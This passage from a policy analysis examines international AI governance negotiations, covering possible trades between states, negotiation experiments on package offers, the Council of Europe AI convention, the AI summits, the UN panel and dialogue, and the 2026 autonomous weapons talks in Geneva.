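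Developing countries could also bargain with their data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points to the Nagoya Protocol, which can be seen as a deal that gives poorer countries benefits in exchange for access to their genetic resources. Data may be a comparable asset. South Centre complains in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that developing countries risk depending on foreign systems trained on their own national data.

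These countries will probably object that they are owed help and that conditions intrude on their sovereignty. Free Chinese models also weaken the offer. Suppose a country would gain 50 points from access to leading models and lose 20 from following the safety rules, for a net gain of 30. If free models already give it 35 of the 50 points, the new access adds only 15, and it will refuse.

A third proposal would give countries market access in exchange for compliance. Robert Trager and other researchers suggest an international organization that would certify whether states meet AI safety standards. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country that joined would gain access to the certified markets, and existing members would gain another country that enforces the standards. The Montreal Protocol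 used similar trade restrictions. The plan would work best if both the United States and China joined, but the US government rejects global governance and would probably object to an outside certifier. Countries with few regulators might fail certification even if they wanted to comply.

The fourth exchange is between the United States and its allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a US-led partnership that would train advanced models together and make them available to licensed organizations in participating countries. The computing cluster would need to be secure enough to resist spying by other states. Allies would get models they could not build alone, and the United States would get partners and tighter control over who has access.

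Allies might worry about depending on the United States for AI. In June 2026 the US government abruptly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which disrupted companies and governments abroad, according to Capelouto. An ally that gives up its own AI project in exchange for access to US models would want a guarantee that the US would not suddenly restrict that access.

Of the four exchanges, only chips for safety would be directly between the two leading powers, and it has the weakest case for mutual benefit. If both governments care mainly about who is ahead, one side's gain is roughly the other's loss. The case for mutual benefit looks stronger for the other three exchanges, though no government has publicly said how much it would give for any of them.

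### How packages reveal priorities

Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to announce their priorities, but they can reveal them through offers. Suppose state B offers to let state A inspect a tenth of its data centers in return for a full supply of chips. B later raises the offer to a third, then to half, but never lowers its demand for chips. A can infer that B cares more about getting chips than about keeping inspectors out. B could be bluffing, but that would be risky, since A might believe it.

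*Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) combined 42 samples totaling 1,728 negotiating pairs. Pairs who made more package offers, which cover several issues at once, tended to reach higher joint gains (a correlation of 0.31), while pairs who made more single-issue offers tended to reach lower ones (−0.23). The advantage of packages remained when the researchers accounted for how openly people shared information, and it was about the same in Western and non-Western samples.

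They then studied 48 pairs of Chinese senior managers who negotiated the sale of a cartoon series. Less trusting managers made more package offers. Early packages usually demanded a lot on every issue and contained no useful trade. The pairs who did best kept exchanging packages and, by the last quarter of the talks, were proposing more trades between issues than the other pairs. Only packages with such trades were clearly linked to higher joint gain.

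In a final experiment, 69 pairs of students negotiated online for 15 minutes. The researchers told some that their counterpart had answered an earlier questionnaire honestly, and told others that they could not judge the counterpart's honesty. The share of offers that were packages was about 19 percentage points higher in the low-trust pairs. Trust had its own advantages, but the low-trust pairs made up for its absence with packages, and joint gains were almost identical in the two groups.

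These results are encouraging for governments, with some reservations. The low-trust students were only unsure about each other, and the researchers avoided describing anyone as dishonest, whereas Washington and Beijing start with much deeper suspicion. Every pair in both experiments reached agreement, so the results cover the quality of deals but not the risk of impasse. None of the 42 samples tested package offers among more than two parties.

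Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, tested whether people need to negotiate issues together. In their main experiment, 510 people bargained in buyer-seller pairs over three items. About half of the items were worth trading. Some people could make offers on any bundle of items, and others only on one item at a time. They also had different information. Some knew only their own values, some also knew the total gain available, and some knew everything.

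Bundles help because a buyer can let the seller choose which items to sell. Suppose each of three items is worth 50 to the buyer, and they cost the seller 40, 90 and 40. Both know that the best deal would produce a total gain of 20, but neither knows the other's values. The buyer can offer 40 for any one item, 90 for any two or 140 for all three, and would gain 10 from any of these deals. The seller does best by selling the two items that cost 40 each for 90 in total, and also gains 10. This is the best deal, and they reach it without the buyer learning what each item costs the seller.

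The table shows how often pairs traded items that offered a small gain.

| What people knew | Share of small-gain items traded |
|---|---|
| Only their own values | 57% |
| Also the total gain, one item at a time | 54% |
| Also the total gain, bundles allowed | 72% |
| Everything | 81% |

Bundling made no significant difference for people who knew only their own values. This seriously limits its relevance to AI talks, where governments rarely know how much they could gain in total. Bundling also did not significantly raise the overall share of available gains that people captured, which was between 75% and 82% in every condition. When a lot was at stake, people who knew the total were more likely to hold out for a larger share and lose the deal.

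People also tended to start with single items and move to bundles later. Bochet and colleagues warn against this urge to "start simple", which puts later trades at the same risk as leaving the hardest issue until last. Their warning resembles the argument against early concession, but it concerns the order of issues and would apply even to negotiators who concede nothing.

### Should governments link issues across forums?

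Bundling issues is difficult in AI diplomacy because governments discuss safety, trade, development and weapons in different places. Suppose A and B negotiate inspections in a safety forum and chips in a trade forum, and each delegation can bargain only over its own subject. Neither state can then offer a concession on one subject to get everything it wants on the other, so both forums will probably settle near the middle and the two states will miss a trade they could have made. Chatham House cites a UN panel's finding that there are more than 40 types of AI governance instruments, most of them voluntary.

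Leaders can link issues that their delegations cannot, but they don't always want to. The Next Web reported that chips and rare earths were part of the same negotiations at the Beijing summit in May 2026 but did not move together. Disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The United States and China seem to be forgoing this trade mostly by choice, and merging forums would not change that.

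Some issues are better kept apart. MacCarthy and Schonander want US–China safety talks to exclude export controls, access to American models and limits on open models. Under their proposal, technical experts would exchange testing methods and ways to reduce risks, and neither side would have to give anything up. Members of Congress who favor tighter export controls could still support such talks. In 2024 the two governments sent very different delegations to Geneva, and the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

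Linking issues can also put an easy agreement at risk. Suppose separate safety talks have an 80% chance of giving each country 20 points, for an average of 16. A larger deal that includes chips would give each country 40 points, but if its chance of success is only 30%, its average is 12, and the countries would do better to keep the issues separate. The larger deal is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 40%, or if the countries could still reach the safety agreement after it failed.

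Some cooperation requires no concessions in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, which a country would probably want even its adversaries to use. If states treated safety as a bargaining chip, a government might delay measures it already favored in the hope of winning concessions for them.

Separate talks also have a drawback. MacCarthy and Schonander prefer "parallel" action, in which neither country adopts a safety measure only because the other does. Any resulting agreement would be shallow by design, because parallel action cannot produce a restraint that each side would accept only if the other did too. Shared research could still change what governments want to do, and MacCarthy and Schonander allow for firmer limits once there is more trust.

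The GCSP commentary argues that states usually begin with narrow, practical steps, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. This is compatible with the warning about starting simple if governments choose the early issues carefully. They can agree to keep dangerous models from terrorists without using up anything that either side could trade later, but an early settlement on chips, finance or market access would leave them with less to trade.

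Development and safety are probably the best issues to bundle because governments rank them so differently. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that the UN dialogue produce both a framework for evaluating advanced models and one for capacity and access. Delegates could then tie progress on one to progress on the other. The United States might refuse to take part, but China and the EU also have technology and training to offer. The dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

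## AI declarations and conventions that were agreed

The seventh premise is that AI talks stall because of missed trades. Hasty compromise should be easiest to find in agreed texts, because negotiators who stop looking for trades too soon still reach a deal. Since 2022, governments have agreed on a human rights convention on AI, a series of summit declarations, and a UN resolution that created a scientific panel and a global dialogue. All are weaker than some participants wanted, but only the convention left enough of a record to show roughly when anyone gave way. The main concession in it came late, after long argument, and was meant to keep the United States involved.

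A weak text results from premature closure only if someone conceded early and the parties then overlooked a deal that all of them would have preferred.

### Five versions of the Council of Europe's convention

The convention commits its parties to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Council of Europe members drafted it between 2022 and 2024 with the EU and eleven observer states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The drafting committee's chair proposed the first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It covered public and private actors and banned some uses of AI, such as harmful social scoring that decides who gets essential services.

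The chair dropped the proposed bans on certain AI uses first. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan doubted that the bans were feasible, Malta thought they had no place in rules about a technology, and Sweden asked why the chair had picked those uses. The chair's next text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had no article on banned practices. It is dated January 2023. Negotiations began that month, according to ECNL's civil society statement *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023).

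This is the closest thing in the record to an early concession, because the chair dropped the bans after one round of written comments, before the states had bargained over them. Some of the most likely defenders of the bans were also silent. According to Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission told EU countries in August 2022 to stop engaging in the negotiations, and it had no mandate to negotiate for them until November. The EU wanted to finish its own AI law first. Later versions of the convention brought back a weaker form of the idea. The July 2023 draft required each state to have a mechanism for pausing or banning certain uses, but the final text only requires states to assess whether they need such measures.

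The rules on companies and security took much longer to settle.

| Version | Private companies | Defense and national security |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered, with extra duties for public bodies | Defense excluded; states may restrict some rights for national security |
| January 2023 | Covered | Defense excluded |
| July 2023 | Not mentioned | States keep the exceptions that existing law allows them |
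| December 2023 | Three rival options | Four rival options on security; a proposal to exclude defense |
| May 2024 | Each state must address the risks, but chooses how | Defense excluded; states need not apply the treaty to national security activities |

Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the drafts and finds that direct regulation of private actors disappeared in July 2023. But the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) did not exempt companies. It applied to any AI system that could interfere with human rights and no longer specified who had to be running it. The chair marked this wording as a proposal the committee had not yet discussed.

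Five months later, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) included nearly the same wording as one of three options. Under another option, states would apply the treaty to public bodies and take "appropriate steps" on private ones. The third included a duty to address risks from companies "progressively". So the chair's wording in July probably hid the disagreement for a while without settling it.

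The exemptions for defense and national security have different histories. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts national defense outside its remit, so excluding it from the first draft was hardly a concession. National security is a wider category that can include police and intelligence work. In December 2023, the states were still choosing between four versions of an exception for it, three of which mentioned only "essential" security interests. The final text drops that word, although it still includes an expectation that security activities will comply with international law. ECNL and other groups had proposed that neither subject get a blanket exemption.

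### What the Europeans gave up, and for whom

Euractiv (2023) reported in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* that the United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Israel, had pushed from the start to limit the treaty to public bodies. Around the start of June 2023, the United States proposed an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover a country's companies only if its government chose to include them. The European Commission wanted public bodies and companies covered by default. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024), Europeans wanted American support but feared that an opt-in would fundamentally weaken the treaty.

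In the negotiations over the Council of Europe's AI treaty, neither side gave way for months on whether to cover private companies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) describes a stalemate at the committee's January 2024 meeting, where the United States and its allies threatened not to sign. In March, when the committee had to finish, some observers feared that the talks would collapse, according to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*. The committee then agreed that every state must address the risks from private companies. Each state declares whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". This was a compromise, since the United States could not ignore companies but did not have to bind them to the treaty's rules.

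This concession came late, when the first draft was 21 months old, Washington's priority was well known, and the negotiators had several written alternatives. They could also have adopted a stricter treaty without the United States. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reports that the United States, Canada and Japan were observers without votes. The United States had influence because most of the leading AI companies are there, which made its signature valuable.

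The Europeans may still have missed a chance to accept looser rules on companies in return for stronger monitoring. Euractiv listed other open disputes, including whether outside experts would take part in monitoring the treaty and how far states could restrict access to remedies. The final text shows little sign of such a bargain. States' own representatives monitor the treaty, and Stoyanova finds that several rights, such as a right to human review of decisions, disappeared during drafting. If the Europeans received something in exchange, it was mainly American participation. Euractiv's anonymous source added that the Council of Europe hoped Washington would pay for outreach, as it did for the Council's convention on cybercrime.

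The record does not show whether anyone discussed a better package. The committee moved its drafting into closed meetings, according to Statewatch at the request of the United States, and governments' positions remain confidential. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents in 2025, the committee's secretariat told her they were not public. The drafts show when the wording changed, but a government may have dropped its objection weeks before or after that.

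### Signatures without ratifications

The concession achieved its immediate purpose. Britain, Israel and the United States signed on September 5, 2024, the first day they could, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. None of the five had ratified by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU, out of 21 signatories, had ratified, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, and none of the 15 members that signed has ratified.

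Weakening a treaty to attract a reluctant state is a gamble on what that state does later. Suppose the Europeans value a strict treaty without the United States at 60 points. A weaker treaty is worth 80 to them if the United States ratifies it and 40 if it never does. If *p* is the probability of ratification, the weaker treaty is the better choice when

80*p* + 40(1 − *p*) > 60, or *p* > 1/2.

European negotiators had reasons to think the chance was lower than that. A treaty normally needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and a presidential election was due in November 2024. American industry was also lobbying against binding rules. SIIA, a software trade association, urged the secretary of state in its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) to keep such rules out of the treaty while Congress was still debating its own approach. A signature still has some value without ratification,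 because a signatory is not supposed to defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join.

American domestic politics and the change of government in January 2025 explain why the United States has not ratified the treaty better than anything the negotiators overlooked. They do not explain the delay elsewhere, such as in Norway, which declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations to companies in full but has not ratified it either. The delay may also be ordinary. The cybercrime convention, which needed the same number of ratifications, opened for signature in 2001 and entered into force 31 months later, in 2004. The United States ratified it in 2006. The AI convention had been open for 27 months in December 2026.

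The convention might change little even once it is in force. The Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights obligations, and that governments may comply by keeping existing measures. The EU will carry out its duties mainly through its AI Act, which it had adopted anyway and has since softened. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. The convention therefore comes close to the definition of a shallow agreement. Stoyanova is more hopeful and argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because courts can use the treaty's principles when they interpret human rights law.

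Some of the treaty's modesty was deliberate. In 2020, before any draft existed, an expert committee suggested a "framework" convention with broad principles as one option. According to Stoyanova's summary, the committee reasoned that detailed rules might be premature, that more states would join a framework convention, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the final draft but with regret, noting in its opinion that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. It asked governments to cover companies fully when they ratified, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

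Premature closure therefore explains little of this case. It may account for the loss of the bans, but the dispute over companies looks like a real conflict of interests, which the Europeans resolved by making concessions in return for an uncertain American commitment.

### Four AI summits

The summits are harder to judge because each has a different host, which prepares the declaration in private, but their outcomes are easier to compare.

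| Summit | Governments that endorsed the main text | Severe risks from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Warning of possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers); China joined neither | Safety central; companies promised to set limits |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China; the United States and Britain refused | Little attention |
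| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the United States and China | No mention |

If we compare only the Bletchley Park and New Delhi declarations, the one with wider support, New Delhi, was weaker on safety. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that it left out *frontier AI*, the most capable models, and took much of its aspirational language from earlier UN resolutions. Diplomats like such phrases because governments have already accepted them, so the phrases can serve as an easy point of agreement, as an even split does in bargaining experiments.

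Companies' promises also became weaker. In Seoul, developers promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In New Delhi, they promised to share anonymized information about how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. However, IAPS reports that several companies had still not published the safety plans they promised in Seoul.

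The Paris declaration contained less on severe risks than its predecessors, yet it lost two of the governments that had signed at both earlier summits. This does not fit the idea that hosts gained support by weakening safety language. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while the new American administration objected to excessive regulation. No single change of wording would have satisfied both, but a package that combined firmer language on security threats with lighter language on governance might have.

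The change of government in Washington is a strong rival explanation. The Biden administration supported the Bletchley and Seoul texts. By the New Delhi summit, the US delegation was rejecting global governance, so a declaration with real obligations would probably have lost US support again. The American position left no room for a binding safety rule, so negotiators did not miss a chance to agree on one.

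As host, India also deliberately shifted the summit's focus to "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth, which are closer to the priorities that developing countries express at the UN. A government that ranks development above safety may not consider the New Delhi declaration weaker than Bletchley's, but the declaration did not contain the finance or technology that these governments ask for. India gained more outside the text, announcing infrastructure investment pledges worth over $250 billion. A host that mainly wants investment and a successful event has little reason to risk a refusal by pressing for stronger commitments.

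Groups of like-minded states have not done much better. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, several participants questioned what Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, had to offer, and speakers saw the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization as more about optics than clear commitments. These are the anonymous opinions of people at one, largely Western, discussion. But if they are right, AI declarations are shallow even where nobody has to accommodate a rival, which suggests that many governments don't want to bind themselves yet.

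The summits provide only circumstantial evidence of premature closure. One would expect borrowed language and fixed dates if delegations settled for the first acceptable text, but also if a host knew in advance that nothing stronger could pass. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the drafts and the delegations' comments on them.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution creating the Global Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members report on the evidence. States had promised both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on technology.

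The resolution limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI. The negotiators inherited this limit from a March 2024 General Assembly resolution on safe AI, which the United States had proposed, although it looks like an early concession to the military powers because it excluded a large subject before the bodies had met. The later resolution does not show who insisted on keeping the limit, or whether they offered anything in return.

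There were good reasons to leave military uses out. A panel of independent scientists could learn little about military AI without access to secret information, and governments were already discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere. A dispute over weapons could also have delayed progress on subjects where states agree. But the exclusion means that a country that cares most about military restraint cannot use this forum to offer support on development in exchange for that restraint. Secretary-General António Guterres still renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening session.

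The first Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. It mainly produced a summary by the two co-chairs and a public discussion of the panel's first report. The participants negotiated no commitments. Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD (2026) lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, but governments did not have to adopt any of them. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicize the evidence.

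At the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, several participants saw the outcome as a partial success. The panel's report had brought safety and security into a UN discussion that had centered on capacity building, and some thought developing countries had their first real opportunity to shape global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. Participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantive later in the year unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

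The UN outcome was modest mostly by design. States created the Dialogue for discussion, so its lack of commitments does not show that participants conceded too soon. American opposition also limited what a stronger design could have achieved. The United States let the resolution pass by consensus, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The resolution's mild terms had not secured lasting American support, and the United States had also not ratified the convention, despite its softened terms.

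The Dialogue may also be too slow to keep up with AI. According to the panel, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it will increase by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months before the second session in May 2027. The General Assembly has given the panel a three-year term but has not authorized any sessions of the Dialogue beyond that second one.

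### The defense of modest texts

Defenders of these texts can reply that governments must agree on the problem before they can agree on rules. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular scientific assessment that Bengio also chairs. Participants in the July 2026 discussion thought international forums were converging on a shared list of risks, partly because of that report and the UN panel's. They noted that Chinese AI law includes the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. The evidence does not establish that the report caused this, but the overlap is a better result than one would expect from a declaration with no legal force.

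Modest texts may also be useful in an emergency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when inaction has become too damaging. Governments would already have a panel studying the evidence and a convention whose parties can change their declarations to cover companies fully instead of relying on "other measures". If negotiators had held out for a complete treaty in 2024, governments might have had neither.

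This defense is strongest for texts that include a way to strengthen them later, as the Montreal Protocol did. The convention provides for regular meetings of its parties, but only once it is in force. The summit series has no such mechanism, and its treatment of frontier AI has weakened since Seoul. The G7's reporting framework for AI developers has also lost prominence. Officials updated it in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention it in their texts a month later.

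*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026) attributes the series' limited influence to informal arrangements, agendas that depend on the host, and a temporary secretariat. It recommends a permanent secretariat, technical meetings between summits, and two tracks of participation, so that wider public engagement does not displace work on frontier AI. These changes would protect work on safety from a host with other priorities, and regular meetings would give officials time to learn what other governments want. The two tracks could also separate negotiations on safety from those on development, which would make it harder for governments to trade one for the other.

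## AI talks that postponed binding commitments

People who concede early in laboratory negotiations usually get a deal, even if it is a poor one. If governments behave similarly, talks that end by postponing the main decision should contain few early concessions. The talks on autonomous weapons and those between the United States and China test this prediction, along with the premise that AI talks stall because negotiators miss possible trades. In both cases, concessions came late or not at all, and at least one powerful government seems to have preferred no binding agreement.

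### Autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first discussed autonomous weapons informally in 2014. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts, which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. A review conference in 2021 failed to agree on treaty negotiations. In 2023 the members told the experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). They left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a voluntary code or something in between.

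Governments that wanted a treaty agreed to spend three years on the content of the rules without settling whether the rules would bind anyone. This may have been their most important concession. They had heard the opposing views for nine years by then, so it was hardly an early one. It was closer to leaving the hardest issue until last, and it carried the same risk. By November 2026 the experts had settled much of the easier content, and supporters of a treaty had little left to offer in return for making it binding.

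The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), rests on the understanding that nothing has consensus until everything does. This protected delegations against making piecemeal concessions, because a delegation could accept one paragraph and withdraw its acceptance if it disliked another.

The search for alternatives may have ended too soon. In January 2026 the chair was urging delegations not to suggest new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament program that follows the talks. Any chair with a deadline has to discourage new proposals at some point, and delegations had been working on the draft since 2024, but the conference that would decide what to do with the text was still ten months away.

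The experts adopted their elements by consensus on September 4, 2026, partly by choosing looser words. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes how they loosened the definition. Earlier drafts referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology, which would include a launcher that a missile needs but not a weather station that only sends it data. The final version requires only that the parts operate together. The chair told delegations that the meaning had not changed and that the new words avoided terms they might understand differently. The article casts doubt on this because the new wording could cover any sensor that can feed data to an autonomous weapon, and it predicts that the question will return in later negotiations.

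Meanwhile, more governments came to support binding rules. According to WILPF, a women's peace organization, the number ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week of March 2026, after a group of African states joined. The table combines this with the vote on a UN resolution and counts by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, from Stop Killer Robots (2025) and the campaign's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) and *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

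| Date | What the states supported | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Negotiating on the basis of the experts' draft | 42 |
| August 2026 | The same | Over 70, including 66 parties to the convention |
| August 2026 | A binding agreement, counting every state that had ever endorsed one | 130 |
| October 29, 2026 | A UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 163 |
| November 2026 | A binding agreement, or openness to one, at the review conference | 98 |

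The campaign wants a treaty, so it has reason to count generously, but even its lowest figure for November is about three quarters of the convention's 128 parties.

### The seven-country proposal and its opponents

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new protocol to the convention. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the seven states wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. They did not list any weapons to ban. The negotiators would have started from the experts' elements.

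On October 23 Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower version, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The new text therefore conceded a year to the opponents more than three weeks before the conference opened. The concession came from the chair, however, and a dozen states continued to support the one-year deadline.

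The opponents of binding measures had different positions. The United States favored voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Israel also opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The American position left room for some kind of agreement, but it is harder to see what new agreement Russia would have wanted.

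### Five days in Geneva

The consensus rule let Russia hold up the meeting before anyone had discussed weapons. The previous week, two annual meetings under the convention had ended without adopting an agenda. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and any state to be able to stop them if they became "politicised". Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, explains that Russia's target was the European Union, an observer that had often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. The United States and Britain objected to Russia's terms, but the convention's practice does not allow votes, even on procedure. On Monday, November 16, Russia also blocked the agenda of the review conference.

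Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, so his judgments of the two powers are not neutral. His account of the last two days is still the most detailed. The table follows the mandate as Løvold describes it in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Time | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
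| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to restate existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and nonbinding parts that would presumably be a protocol; then the same without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
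| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the convention's full title refers to prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain weapons. Under the final version, the experts work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be binding.

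Under the 2023 mandate, the experts were to write "a set of elements of an instrument". They will now write an instrument, which is some progress after three years of work. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. According to ABC News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also praised the outcome but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

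### Did supporters of a treaty concede too soon?

The supporters made their largest concessions in the middle of the final night, when the conference had already overrun and the experts' mandate was about to expire. Their behavior looks like the attraction to agreement that Tuncel and colleagues found, in which people accept a poor result because it counts as a deal. Ignorance of the other side's priorities can't explain the concessions, because the supporters had known the American and Russian positions for years.

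Løvold reports no Russian concession in return. The text went through five versions between Friday afternoon and 2:00 a.m. before the two powers accepted a sixth. Russia may have been firmly unwilling to commit to negotiating anything. Or it may have learned from each concession to expect another, much as a government can read an early concession as weakness when capabilities are secret. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations. That fits both explanations, because a delegate who has no authority to agree is in a strong bargaining position, and one who has it might claim otherwise.

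The supporters might have found a better trade by treating different kinds of weapons separately. Stop Killer Robots wants an outright ban on weapons that target people, and complains that the experts' text does not address them. Armed forces may care more about systems that shoot down missiles and drones. A protocol that banned the first kind and expressly permitted the second might have suited both sides better than one general rule. This is speculation, since none of the opposing governments has said it would accept such a protocol, and they objected to binding rules in general, not only to their scope. But a request for no new ideas discourages proposals of this kind.

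The supporters had little to offer outside the subject of weapons. Each protocol to the convention covers one category of weapon, and the delegates had no authority over trade or chips. The only other thing Russia clearly wanted was to restrict the European Union's speaking time. EU members considered this a matter of principle, and a deal on it would have rewarded Russia for blocking the agenda.

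Russia accepted the final text, though it could have blocked that version too and let the expert group expire. It probably preferred more talks in a forum where it has a veto to a treaty negotiation elsewhere. If so, the supporters had some bargaining power that they seem not to have used. They might have gotten "negotiate" into the text if they had arrived with a credible plan to leave the forum. But Russia might have let them go, since it could ignore their treaty.

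The best explanation is that the main opponents preferred no binding agreement to any the supporters could have accepted. Under a consensus rule, the least enthusiastic states then limited what could be agreed, as Underdal's law predicts. Distrust made the week's talks worse, especially in the dispute over the EU. Secrecy seems to have mattered little, because governments were still arguing about whether to have binding rules and had not yet reached how to check compliance.

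### What a vote would change

The supporters have other routes. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN secretary-general then asks the others whether to hold a negotiating conference. The conference goes ahead if a majority agrees, which means at least 65 of the 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. But some of them would probably hesitate to start without the countries that build the weapons.

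States could also go to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, but the Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days later. A group of willing states can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines. The secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged her government to prepare such a parallel process for autonomous weapons.

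Adopting a treaty by vote prevents any single state from blocking the text, but no state has to ratify it. Russia never signed the Arms Trade Treaty, and the United States signed but did not ratify it. Neither they nor China joined the mine ban. Such a treaty may still influence states that stay out, by making a weapon less acceptable or harder to buy. It can also weaken when its members feel threatened by a state outside it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they would leave the mine ban because of the danger from Russia.

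Whether the supporters should wait depends on how likely the opponents are to change their minds. Suppose a protocol that includes the United States and Russia would be worth 100 points to the supporters. A treaty without them is worth 40 if work starts now and 30 if it starts after two more years of talks, because more armies will own the weapons by then. If *p* is the chance that the current talks produce the full protocol, waiting is better when

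100*p* + 30(1 − *p*) > 40, or *p* > 1/7.

One chance in seven may be optimistic after a week in which Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". But the supporters could begin outside talks while the experts meet, and the opponents might become a little more flexible if they faced a treaty written without them.

### The United States and China

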